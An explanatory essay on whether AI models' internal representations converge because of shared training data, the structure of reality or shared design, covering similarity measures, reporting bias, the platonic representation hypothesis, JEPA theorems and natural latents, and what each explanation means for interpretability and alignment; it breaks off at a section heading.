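# Do AI models converge on their data or on reality, and what would each mean for alignment?

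## Two explanations for why models represent things alike

An artificial neural network turns every input, whether a word, a sentence or a photograph, into a long list of numbers, which it uses for the rest of its computation. The meaning of these numbers emerges in training, without engineers choosing it, as an algorithm adjusts the network's internal settings to improve its performance on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Laboratories train their networks separately, from different random starting points and often on different data, so each network could represent inputs in its own way. Researchers began comparing networks' representations in the mid-2010s. They found them often similar though far from identical, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), and a few studies found more similarity among strong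 models than among weak ones.

One explanation is that models represent things alike because nearly all of them learn from similar data, namely text that people wrote and pictures that people took. The other is that the text and pictures describe a single reality, whose structure any capable learner would pick up. Which explanation is right matters for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Several alignment plans depend on models having similar internals that people can understand. Developers would have more control over that similarity if it came from training data, which they can change, than if it came from the structure of the world.

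### From lists of numbers to a similarity score

A model represents each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers that it computes from the input. Formally, a representation is a function $f$ that assigns a vector $f(x)$ to every input $x$. Models compute in successive layers, each with its own vectors, and researchers usually study one layer at a time.

Two models can't be usefully compared number by number, because their vectors may have different numbers of entries, and even two runs of the same training recipe start from different random settings. As Ramidi and Scharp (2026) explain in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, the vector for "cat" will therefore point in a different direction after each run. But "cat" will relate to everything else in the same way in both runs. So researchers first compute how similar each input is to every other input within each model, usually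 with the inner product $K(x_i,x_j)=\langle f(x_i),f(x_j)\rangle$. For vectors of length 1, the inner product is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The full table of these values is the model's kernel. Researchers then compare the two models' kernels. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described this comparison to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

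Take four words, dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and two models with these (invented) similarities:

| Pair | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| dog–wolf | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| cat–wolf | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog–jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| cat–jellyfish | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| wolf–jellyfish | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the share of an input's $k$ closest neighbours that two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. It ranges from 0 to 1. With $k=1$, both models have dog as the nearest neighbour of cat and of wolf, and cat as the nearest neighbour of jellyfish. But dog is closest to cat in model A and to wolf in model B. The models agree on three of the four inputs, so the score is 0.75.

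Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses the whole table. It first centres each kernel by subtracting row and column averages, so that an entry records whether a pair is more or less similar than usual. Then it multiplies the two centred tables $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ entry by entry, adds up the products, and scales the sum so that identical tables score 1:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L)=\frac{\mathrm{Trace}(\bar K\bar L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Trace}(\bar K\bar K)\;\mathrm{Trace}(\bar L\bar L)}}$$

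CKA for the four animals is about 0.96, because both models put the jellyfish far from the mammals and that large contrast outweighs their disagreement about the dog. The two models therefore look nearly identical on CKA, even though they look noticeably different on the other measure.

(Much of the literature calls a high score "representational alignment". The phrase has nothing to do with alignment in the safety sense.)

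### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) generalized from these observations. It proposed that neural networks with different data, tasks and architectures are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which represents how likely the events behind the data are to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. On this view, text and images are like the shadows, and models are learning to represent the reality that produces them.

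Their first experiment tested 78 vision models on 19 image-classification tasks, counting a task as solved if a model reached 80% of the best score in the group. They then measured the models' similarity on 1,000 photographs of places, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours. Models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another, while the weak models varied. But the 17 vision transformers, which include the largest models in the group, learned mainly from big collections of photographs, and many of the other 61 models learned from synthetic images. The better models were probably also more likely to have been trained on photographs, so this result alone doesn't rule out either explanation.

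The second experiment compared vision models with language models. Huh and colleagues fed 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and their captions to the language models, then compared the kernel over images with the kernel over captions, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. Longer captions raised the score, as did training on images and captions together. OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained this way, matched the language models best, but the match weakened after further training on image classification.

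All these language models, from families such as BLOOM and the first LLaMA, are weak by the standards of late 2026, and their scores were low. The highest was 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two models' lists of ten neighbours had one or two in common. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 by chance (10 in 1,023), so the agreement is real but small. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference still to be explained.

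The evidence for convergence also depends on how similarity is measured. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first used CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even among models of one type. It then switched to nearest neighbours, on the grounds that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. Still, its main result rests on a measure adopted after another had barely shown the trend. Later work, beginning with *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), corrected both measures for chance agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the growth in neighbour overlap remains after this correction, while most of the growth in CKA does not.

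Even a perfect score would not establish the hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp separate three claims that the original paper does not distinguish: that models share a structure, that this structure is accurate, and that it captures reality at its most fundamental. The experiments measure the first. The second needs further evidence, and Huh and colleagues offer some. Language models whose representations were more similar to a vision model's also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Ramidi and Scharp reject outright the step to fundamental reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models converge on the structure of whatever generates their observations, without specifying what that is. This reading is enough for alignment, provided that what generates the observations includes more than human habits of writing and photography.

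### What would change if the data, the world or the design changed

That condition is easier to examine as a question about interventions. Suppose two models agree, and their developers could rerun history with one thing changed.

If the convergence is data-determined, the models represent things alike because they learned from the same data or from data that people produced in similar ways. Retraining them on a very different record of the same world, such as sonar echoes, would change their representations. If the convergence is reality-determined, their representations would keep the same arrangement after the switch to sonar, at least for the things sonar can detect, and would change only if the world were different.

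Models might also converge because they are built and trained alike, which would make the convergence design-determined. Most of the models in these studies are transformers or convolutional networks, and they share training methods too. Design-determined convergence would persist if the models were trained on different data, even data from a different world, but would disappear if their architectures and training methods were different.

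In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights had a CKA similarity of 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Untrained models have seen no data, so their similarity can come only from their architecture and the shared test inputs. The paper concludes that the similarity remaining after training comes from shared architecture and shared text statistics. The two scores don't establish this, because training might remove similarity the models started with and add a smaller amount that they learned, and a single overall score can't separate the two. The 78 vision models are also evidence against the architecture explanation. Forty-nine of them had the same small architecture and the same type of training objective but different image sets. If most of the weak models came from that group, as seems likely, their common design did little to make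 them agree.

Design can also make representations alike in subtler ways. *Representation biases* (2025) suggests that all systems may first learn whichever features are easiest, and that these features then dominate their representations even if they aren't the most important to the computation. Huh and colleagues themselves attribute convergence partly to deep networks' bias toward simple solutions, along with larger models and the pressure to solve many tasks at once. The task a model trains on doesn't fit neatly under either data or design. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats it as a separate cause, because developers can label the same images for different purposes and get different representations.

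One explanation need not account for everything. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) model a representation as the sum of three parts: a signal that depends only on the input, a bias from the particular model and its training, and noise from having seen too few examples. They define the signal as the set of attributes an object has. This leaves open whether an attribute belongs to the object or to the way people describe it, and they note that the field has no consensus on what models converge to.

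### Why the data and the world are hard to pull apart

The effect of design can be tested directly, since anyone with enough computing power can build a different network. The effects of data and reality are harder to separate, because the world causes the data. People who go hiking meet mountains and trails together, so they write "mountain" and "trail" together, and a language model trained only on text gives the two words similar vectors. Ramidi and Scharp describe this chain, from things that occur together in the world, through human experience, to words and pixels that occur together in the data. A model trained on that data reflects both the world and the human record of it.

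Experimenters can partly separate the two explanations by varying the data. Two models trained on the same dataset may agree because both have learned its quirks. Agreement across datasets is better evidence that models converge on reality, and agreement between text and image models is better still, as Quanta Magazine explains. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the platonic paper, told the magazine that language and vision models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". But Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who advised three of the paper's four authors, pointed out that Wikipedia's images and captions contain very similar information by design. People also chose what to photograph, and other people wrote the captions.

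Huh and colleagues recorded which pixel colours appear near one another in small photographs, and separately extracted a language model's representations of 20 colour words. Both sources gave roughly the same map of colours, and the map resembled CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances represent differences that look equal to people. Human vision helped to shape the photographs, the colour words and CIELAB, so the physics of light may not fully explain the match. As Ramidi and Scharp point out, ordinary cameras record only the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and image compression discards detail that people rarely notice. Data suited to a bee's eyes, which see ultraviolet but not red, might produce a different map.

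Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) use cases like the bee's to make a general objection in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. In biology, an animal's "umwelt" is the part of the world it can sense and act on. The researchers argue that systems come to represent things alike to the extent that their data, goals and bodies or architectures overlap, and that the models compared so far all share a human umwelt. On the platonic account, there is one best representation, so departures from it are errors, which should be haphazard and shrink as models improve. On the Umwelt account, some differences are systematic and will persist because they suit different circumstances.

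In *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gyges defends the opposite view. Gyges allows that people may somehow have arranged for pictures of oranges to line up with the word "orange", but thinks it far more likely that both represent oranges. That seems right about oranges, but it is weaker as a general argument, because Gyges is rejecting the hypothesis that there should be no correlation at all between models, and the data explanation also predicts a correlation.

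The most useful evidence comes from cases where text and the world differ. Ramidi and Scharp use dragons as an example. Models place both the English and the Portuguese word for dragon near the words for serpent and monster, and they place pictures of dragons near pictures of serpents and monsters. Since dragons don't exist, this convergence has to come from the human record. The two explanations are distinct only if "reality" means what a learner could find without reading or viewing what people made. If stories counted as part of reality too, every fact about the data would also be a fact about reality, and the explanations would be the same.

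Reporting bias, the gap between how often something happens and how often people write about it or photograph it, provides another kind of test case. For example, newspapers report plane crashes far more than safe landings. If models converge on the frequencies in the text, they are following their data. If they agree on the true frequencies even though the text is skewed, that is evidence that they converge on reality.

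The dividing line is less sharp than it looks in these examples. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes several layers of environment that learners can share: the laws of physics, a typical scale of about a metre and a second, a set of senses, and human language. According to the essay, alien visitors would probably have the concepts of arithmetic and solid objects whatever they had read, but would learn the concepts of apples, money and promises only if they studied Earth or human data. The question of whether models converge on their data or on reality may well need a separate answer for each concept.

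### Three hopes for alignment

The first practical hope is that interpretability tools built for one model will work on others. These tools, such as probes, steering directions and feature dictionaries, read or change a model's internal representations.

A further hope is that models will use human concepts, so that people can express what they want in terms the model already has. The alignment researcher John Wentworth relies on this in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into a strong AI's internal vocabulary if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that the world itself favours certain high-level concepts, and Wentworth and others have tried to make it precise with a mathematical notion called the natural latent.

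The boldest hope is that models will come to share human values. Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* put the chance that ordinary progress in deep learning would produce aligned AI at about 10%.

As long as developers train models on human text and photographs, the explanations make similar predictions. Their predictions differ when training moves away from human data, for example toward raw sensor readings or trial and error in a simulated world.

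| If convergence is… | Tools carry over to new models | Models use human concepts | Models share human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| data-determined | Old tools fail as the data change; new tools work among models with the same new data | Human concepts fade unless the new data happen to favour them | Whatever support came from human text weakens |
| reality-determined | Tools for features of the world keep working | Concepts that track the world's structure stay; purely cultural ones may go | No guarantee, even if models represent human values accurately |
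| design-determined | Tools keep working only while architecture and training methods stay the same | No particular reason to expect them | No particular reason to expect them |

The values column is the least hopeful, and its entry in the reality row needs some explanation. A model that learned about the world without human text could still form an accurate idea of what people value if it observed them for long enough. But it would hold that idea like any other fact about an animal's behaviour, and an accurate idea of people's values wouldn't by itself make the model act on them. Training on human text might do more to make it act on them, since a model trained to continue that text also learns to speak and reason as people do. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* raises the concern that this might not last. If a model's notion of "good" matches the human one only because both developed under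 similar pressures, the two may agree in all ordinary cases but diverge once a powerful optimiser exploits the differences. Image classifiers already agree with people about apples in natural photographs, but adding a faint pattern of noise, barely visible to a person, is enough to make them label an apple a toaster.

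## What the mathematics says models converge to

Researchers studying released models cannot control the data, the world or the models' design. In a proof, they can specify all three by assumption and work out what an ideal learner would converge to. Huh and colleagues gave such an argument alongside their experiments. Most of it is about data. Only one step connects the data to the world, and that step depends on a strong assumption about how observations relate to events.

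### From co-occurrence to similarity

The idealized world is a sequence of separate events, $z_1,\dots,z_T$. A camera, a microphone or a writer turns each event into an observation, such as a photograph, a sound or a phrase. The learner is contrastive, meaning that it learns by distinguishing positive pairs, which are two observations that occurred close together in time, from negative pairs, which are two observations picked independently at random. It gives every observation a vector and uses the inner product of two vectors to estimate the log odds that the pair is positive. SimCLR, for images, and SimCSE, for sentences, learn in roughly this way.

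Bayes' rule gives the best possible estimate. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of observations $a$ and $b$, let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be their overall frequencies, and let $q$ be the share of pairs that are positive. The log odds are then

$$\log\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)\,P(b)}=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of $a$ and $b$. It compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose mountains and trails each make up 1% of observations. By chance, 0.01% of pairs would consist of a mountain and a trail, in that order. If the real figure is ten times that, their PMI is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Unrelated things have a PMI of 0, and things that occur together less often than chance would predict have a negative PMI. The last term is the same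 for every pair, so it doesn't affect which things are closest to which.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the inner products between learned representations approach the pointwise mutual information (PMI) plus a constant. The kernel becomes a table of co-occurrence statistics, so any two such models trained on data with the same statistics end up with the same kernel.

However, not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that the PMI table can be one if the world is smooth enough, but their condition covers only worlds in which different events never occur together more often than chance. Mountains and trails would violate it because they do occur together more often than that. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is somewhat strict, and note that models could converge without matching the PMI exactly.

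### The step from data to the world

So far the argument concerns only observations. A learner trained on text ends up with the PMI of phrases, however those phrases relate to anything else. To get from there to the world, Huh and colleagues assume that observation is one-to-one: every event produces exactly one observation, and no two events produce the same one. Phrases are then just another set of names for events, and counting how often two names occur together is the same as counting how often the two events do. If event $z_a$ appears as photograph $x_a$ and as caption $y_a$, and likewise for $z_b$, then

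$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(y_a,y_b)$$

An image model and a text model would therefore arrive at the same kernel without sharing any data, and the kernel would describe the events themselves. Reality would determine this convergence if the events were real, but the mathematics doesn't require them to be. Huh and colleagues allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, even if it has no further physical meaning, so the proof applies equally well to the pictures and text of illustrated dragon stories.

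Real observations often lose information. A touch sensor registers the shape of a ball but not its colour, so a red ball and a blue ball produce the same reading, and the PMI of that reading blends the statistics of both. Pictures and words each lose information too. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse, or that an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

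Observation can also be selective. If writers record some kinds of event more readily than others, the frequencies of phrases won't match the frequencies of events, and the proof fails even if the language has exactly one phrase for every event. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed how large the mismatch can be. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed". Plane crashes came up more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes that year and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes.

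Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observation, and they suggest a weaker version for other cases. In this version, two models can become only as similar as their capacities and the mutual information between their inputs allow. Mutual information is how much one input reveals about the other. The caption "a dog" reveals little about a particular photograph, so a text model that reads it can't match the finer distinctions an image model makes.

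Their evidence for the cap is that longer captions raise the score. They had a language model summarize very long image descriptions at several lengths, then compared other language models' representations of the summaries with vision models' representations of the images. The result fits the cap, but the experiment changed only what the models read at test time, not their training data. A direct test of the weaker version would train some models on sparse captions and others on dense ones.

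The cap has another limitation. It allows for information that is missing from the data, but selective reporting also skews the information that remains.

### When writers choose what to report

Suppose that 95% of sheep are white and 5% are black. Writers find white sheep unremarkable, so they mention the colour of only 2% of them, compared with 60% of black sheep. For every 1,000 sheep, the text contains 19 mentions of a white one (2% of 950) and 30 of a black one (60% of 50). About 61% of the colour mentions are of black sheep.

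If the writers covered 100,000 sheep and we split their text in half, each half would contain about 2,450 colour mentions. Two models, each fitted to one half, would usually give estimates within two or three percentage points of each other. Both estimates would be close to 61%, whereas a camera that photographed every sheep would give 5%. More text would bring the two estimates closer to each other but no closer to 5%.

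The gap also affects the geometry of the representations. If black makes up 20% of all colours in both the text and the photographs, the PMI of "sheep" and "black" is $\log(0.61/0.20)\approx 1.1$ in the text and $\log(0.05/0.20)\approx -1.4$ in the photographs. An ideal contrastive learner would place the two close together if trained on the text and far apart if trained on the photographs.

This is data-determined convergence. The text models agree almost perfectly, but their agreement is no evidence about the colour of sheep. Huh and colleagues similarly predict that larger real models will reflect the biases in their data more accurately rather than exaggerate them, so an ideal model of the sheep text would settle at 61%, not 90% or 5%.

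In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. They also asked people to rate how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of 11 colours. Language models from the GPT-2 generation gave answers closer to the skewed text than to people's ratings.

### Whether a stronger learner could correct the text

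A capable language model reads much more than mentions of colour, so it might work out what writers tend to leave out and correct for it. In the sheep example, writers are 30 times as likely to mention the colour of a black sheep as that of a white one. A learner that knew this could divide the odds in the text, 30 to 19 in favour of black, by 30 to get 1 to 19, which matches the true figure of 5% black.

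The hard part for the learner is discovering the factor of 30, which requires evidence other than the colour mentions. The counts would be exactly the same if 61% of sheep were black and writers mentioned the colour of 4.9% of all sheep, regardless of what it was.

Ordinary writing contains many clues about what is normal, as Gordon and Van Durme point out. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do break, and "The tree had no branches" is worth writing only because trees usually have them. Clues about the color of sheep would include the expression "the black sheep of the family" and agricultural statistics.

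Larger models do seem to make some corrections of this kind. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) used the same 521 objects, 198 of which have a single typical colour. For those 198, picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books was right 44% of the time, and small language models did no better. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 82% after seeing five examples, and Google's PaLM scored 81%. As PaLM grew, its answers moved closer to people's judgements and slightly further from the phrase counts. These models date from 2020 and 2022, so such corrections seem to have begun around then, and current models may go much further.

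It is less clear how the models did it. The counts covered only two- and three-word phrases, and they came from books rather than the models' training data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have memorized longer passages that state typical colours outright. If so, the models learned from better text and didn't need to correct for the skewed text.

Larger models and datasets may not help when the data leaves out the relevant information. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in a collection of two billion web images describe a spatial relation visible in the picture, and 1.7% a count of objects. People rarely write "a cat to the left of a dog" when "a cat and a dog" will do. Models trained on this collection were poor at recognising spatial relations and counting objects. Enlarging the models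 or the dataset, or adding captions translated from other languages, didn't give them these skills, but training on captions from annotators instructed to include such details did help. These were older open models trained on short captions, and a language model trained on whole books has far more information to learn from. But even people can't always make up for what others leave unsaid. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about animals' colours matched the poor colour information in sighted people's speech.

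If models trained on libraries with very different reporting habits all recovered the 5% figure, they would have converged on reality. But the true figure wouldn't replace the skewed one, because a language model learns to predict what writers put next, and when a writer mentions a sheep's colour, the more likely word is still "black". The true figure helps only with text that depends on it, such as a survey of breeds. A strong model would therefore benefit from representing both figures, and a probe might find either.

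### Convergence on the data distribution

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* (2025) derives convergence by treating training as Bayesian updating. A learner starts with many possible settings of its parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and each example shifts weight toward the settings that predict it well. As the dataset grows, the weight concentrates on the settings that best approximate the true data distribution. If the models are flexible enough, they all eventually compute the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations will align.

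The "true" data distribution is whatever process generates the training examples, including the habits of the people who wrote them, and it need not match the world. Learners of this kind would all settle at 61% if they trained on the sheep text. The result also assumes that the models learn from similar data, so it supports the data explanation and gives no reason to expect models with different data to agree.

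Computing the same function also doesn't guarantee the same internal representation. A network could double one entry in all its vectors and halve it in the next layer. Its outputs would stay the same, but its inner products, and therefore its kernel, would change. Inferring that models share representations because they share outputs therefore requires a further assumption, such as that the training method favours one internal arrangement over the others.

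The same paper proves what it calls a disunion theorem. Models that differ in how well they can approximate the data learn distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the size of the dataset. More data would thus make models' representations more similar only if the models are equally capable. If this holds in real training, interpretability tools developed on a small model may not work on a much larger one.

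Convergence should also take longer for some pairs of items than for others. *From Plato to Aristotle* puts an upper limit on how much one training example can reveal about the similarity of two items, and the limit is lower for items that occur together less often in the training data. Models should therefore converge early on how similar mountains and trails are, and much later on oranges and Bill Gates. This may be why neighbour scores show a trend that is barely visible in CKA, which counts every pair.

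### A theorem about paired observations

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) presents a theorem that covers models with no type of input in common. It studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn from pairs of inputs that their designers declare to be two views of the same thing. The network maps each input to a vector, and training pulls the two vectors from each pair together. A second term in the training objective keeps the network from giving every input the same vector.

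Suppose the world has a finite number of states $z$, and each medium $m$, such as photographs or text, shows every state as a distinct input $g_m(z)$. Each training pair then corresponds to a pair of states $(z,z')$, which comes from some distribution $\pi$. The model $f$ minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\;\ell\big(f(g_m(z)),\,f(g_m(z'))\big)+\Omega(f)$$

where $\ell$ measures how far apart the two vectors are and $\Omega$ is the term that prevents collapse. Because $g_m$ is one-to-one, $f(g_m(z))$ is just a function of the state. If photographs and text share the same $\pi$, their two training problems are a single problem in different notation and have the same solutions. The objective can't distinguish a set of vectors from a rotated copy of it. So if the solution is otherwise unique, the best image model and the best text model differ only by a rotation. Rotation leaves inner products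 unchanged, which means that the two kernels would be identical and both similarity scores would be 1.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, perfect training, and that every state is equally common in both media. The sheep text breaks the last assumption because black sheep are far more common in it than in the camera's photographs. The training pairs must also link the same states in both media. When they don't, another theorem limits how far apart the models can be, and this limit grows with the difference between the two sets of pairs. In 300 simulated worlds, the actual error never exceeded 18% of the limit.

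Balestriero and LeCun then relax the one-to-one assumption by letting each state have many possible observations, which differ in "nuisance" such as the wording of a caption or the angle of a photograph. They call two observations good views if they share the state but not the nuisance, like two people's captions for the same photograph. Two crops of one photograph are bad views because they also share its angle and lighting. A model that learns from bad views may use part of its representation for the nuisance, and no rotation can match the wording of a caption to the lighting of a photograph.

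Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models come to resemble vision models only through scale. Next-token prediction, the training task of most language models, has the same mathematical form as a JEPA whose pairs consist of a passage and its continuation. The two come from one document, so they share the author's style as well as the subject. Two authors' descriptions of the same scene are connected only indirectly, through chains of passages that happen to continue with the same word, and completing enough of these chains takes an enormous amount of text. This explanation is heuristic, because Balestriero and LeCun's theorems don't cover next-token prediction. They do prove that even ideal next-token training leaves the vectors free to stretch as well as rotate, so two ideal language models can have different kernels.

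In experiments that support the account, they trained an image model on 29,000 Flickr photographs and, separately, several text models of the same size and basic architecture on the captions, five per photograph. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with the image model was 0.062 for the text model trained on pairs of different captions of the same photograph, 0.047 for the one trained on pairs of fragments from a single caption, and 0.042 for the one trained on next-token prediction. Chance would give 0.010. Showing the next-token model two captions of the same photograph together raised its score only to 0.043, so the different-caption model's advantage came from how it used the pairs.

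They then trained a text model with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. They compared it with DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, using the same kind of Wikipedia benchmark as Huh and colleagues. The text model, trained with the good-view method, scored 0.184, while a network of the same size trained on the same texts with next-token prediction scored 0.111. Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 language model more than 600 times larger, scored 0.154. The good-view method needed 42 times fewer training samples to match next-token prediction. All these scores are far from 1, and *Back Into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that scores measured on about 1,000 items fall substantially when the comparison includes millions.

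A bigger problem is that the good views came largely from a system trained on images, although the text model itself was not. For the web images, an automatic captioner wrote two of the three texts for each image, and it processes images with CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's texts with paraphrases made from text alone, in a smaller experiment, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060. This objection doesn't apply to the comparisons between training methods, because every method used the same texts, but it does apply to the finding that the text model beat much larger language models.

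The theorem supports the reality explanation only if the world determines which observations are paired and how often each state appears. In these experiments, people and their software determined both. Changing the pairs can change the representation even when the world stays the same. In one test, two image models learned from the same 7,000 video clips, one by pairing different frames of a clip and the other by pairing crops of a single frame. DINOv2, which was also trained on paired crops, agreed more with the crop-trained model (0.144 versus 0.132). This difference came from the designers' choice of pairs.

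## The natural abstraction hypothesis under each explanation

The proofs so far compare whole tables of similarities, but a person instructing an AI needs it to have the specific concepts the instruction mentions. People care about trees, cars and other people, which nobody can define in terms of atoms. If the world determines such concepts, a person can point at a few trees and rely on the AI to already have the concept of a tree. Otherwise, the AI may have a different concept that fits the same examples.

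### What the hypothesis claims

Wentworth starts by observing that most details of a physical system make no difference far away. A gear contains a vast number of jiggling atoms, but an engineer needs only its angle of rotation to predict the rest of the gearbox. In a sealed box of gas, collisions quickly magnify any small uncertainty about the molecules' positions, until only a few quantities still help with prediction, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

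The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims: most physical systems have short summaries of this kind, people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn to use them. Similarity between AI models is evidence mainly for the third claim, and the models compared so far are not very varied.

*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's research programme, separates the hypothesis that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical description of those abstractions. A theorem about such a description can be correct even if few things in the world fit the description.

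### The natural latent theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one agent's concepts are certain to be expressible in terms of another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which are typically parts of the world separated in space or time. Each agent explains how the two are related by means of a latent, a variable that the agent infers instead of observing. Alice's latent $\Lambda_A$ and Bob's latent $\Lambda_B$ may be quite different, but the two agents must make the same predictions:

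$$P_A(X_1,X_2)=P_B(X_1,X_2)$$

Alice's latent has to meet two conditions. Mediation means that it accounts for everything the observables have in common, so that once Alice knows its value, $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda_A)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda_A)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda_A)$$

Redundancy means that she can work out its value from either observable alone:

$$\Lambda_A=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

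A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately one for two distant chunks of gas in the same container. Measuring either chunk gives the same temperature, and once Alice knows it, she can learn nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

Bob's latent needs to satisfy only mediation for the theorem to guarantee that Alice's natural latent is a function of it. When the conditions hold exactly, mediation makes $X_1$ and $X_2$ independent given any value of Bob's latent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, and independent quantities can't always be equal unless neither of them varies. So each value of Bob's latent fixes a single value of Alice's.

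Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would give this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because it trivially accounts for everything that $X_1$ shares with $X_2$, or he could use $X_2$. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each observable alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

### Two batches of coin flips

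Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin and flips it 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Alice's latent is the kind of coin. Once the kind is known, the morning's flips don't help predict the afternoon's, and either batch alone is enough to identify the kind with near certainty. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent, or close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

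Bob's latent is the number of heads in the morning. It also accounts for everything the two batches share, because the order of those flips carries no information about the coin. If Bob's number is 897, Alice's coin is the 90% kind. But Alice can't recover 897 from the kind of coin, so the translation works in only one direction. It would work in both if Bob's latent were natural too.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder version in which the coin's bias (its chance of landing heads) is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Here Alice tracks only whether heads or tails came up more often in the morning, while Bob tracks the bias. A nearly fair coin may land mostly heads in the morning and mostly tails in the afternoon, so redundancy holds only approximately. Given the afternoon's flips, the average uncertainty about the morning's majority is 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for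 a fair coin toss.

The theorem tolerates such errors. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at most

$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Mediation is exact here, so the limit is about 0.12 bits. A direct calculation gives roughly 0.04. (The majority isn't itself a natural latent, since it doesn't account for everything the batches share, but this half of the theorem requires only redundancy of Alice.)

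If each batch were a single flip, neither flip would reveal much about the bias, so the bias would no longer be a natural latent. Alice and Bob therefore have to agree on how to divide the world into observables, as well as on the probabilities.

### A concept an agent could express but doesn't use

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less than the hypothesis claims. It ensures that Bob's latent contains the information in Alice's, but not that Bob uses Alice's concept or could easily extract it. For example, Bob might store a scrambled copy of all the morning's flips. The kind of coin could still be computed from that copy, but someone inspecting Bob's memory might never find it. An interpretability tool that looks for a single direction in a network's vectors could likewise miss information that the vectors contain.

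Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect more. A natural latent contains the least information that accounts for what the observables share, so a system that has to compress its information before making a prediction should tend to keep the latent and drop the rest. The latent is also the most information a system can recover from either observable alone, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Both arguments are plausible for neural networks, which have limited capacity and often receive incomplete inputs. But they describe tendencies, and experiments are needed to measure how strong these are in real networks.

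### What makes the agents agree

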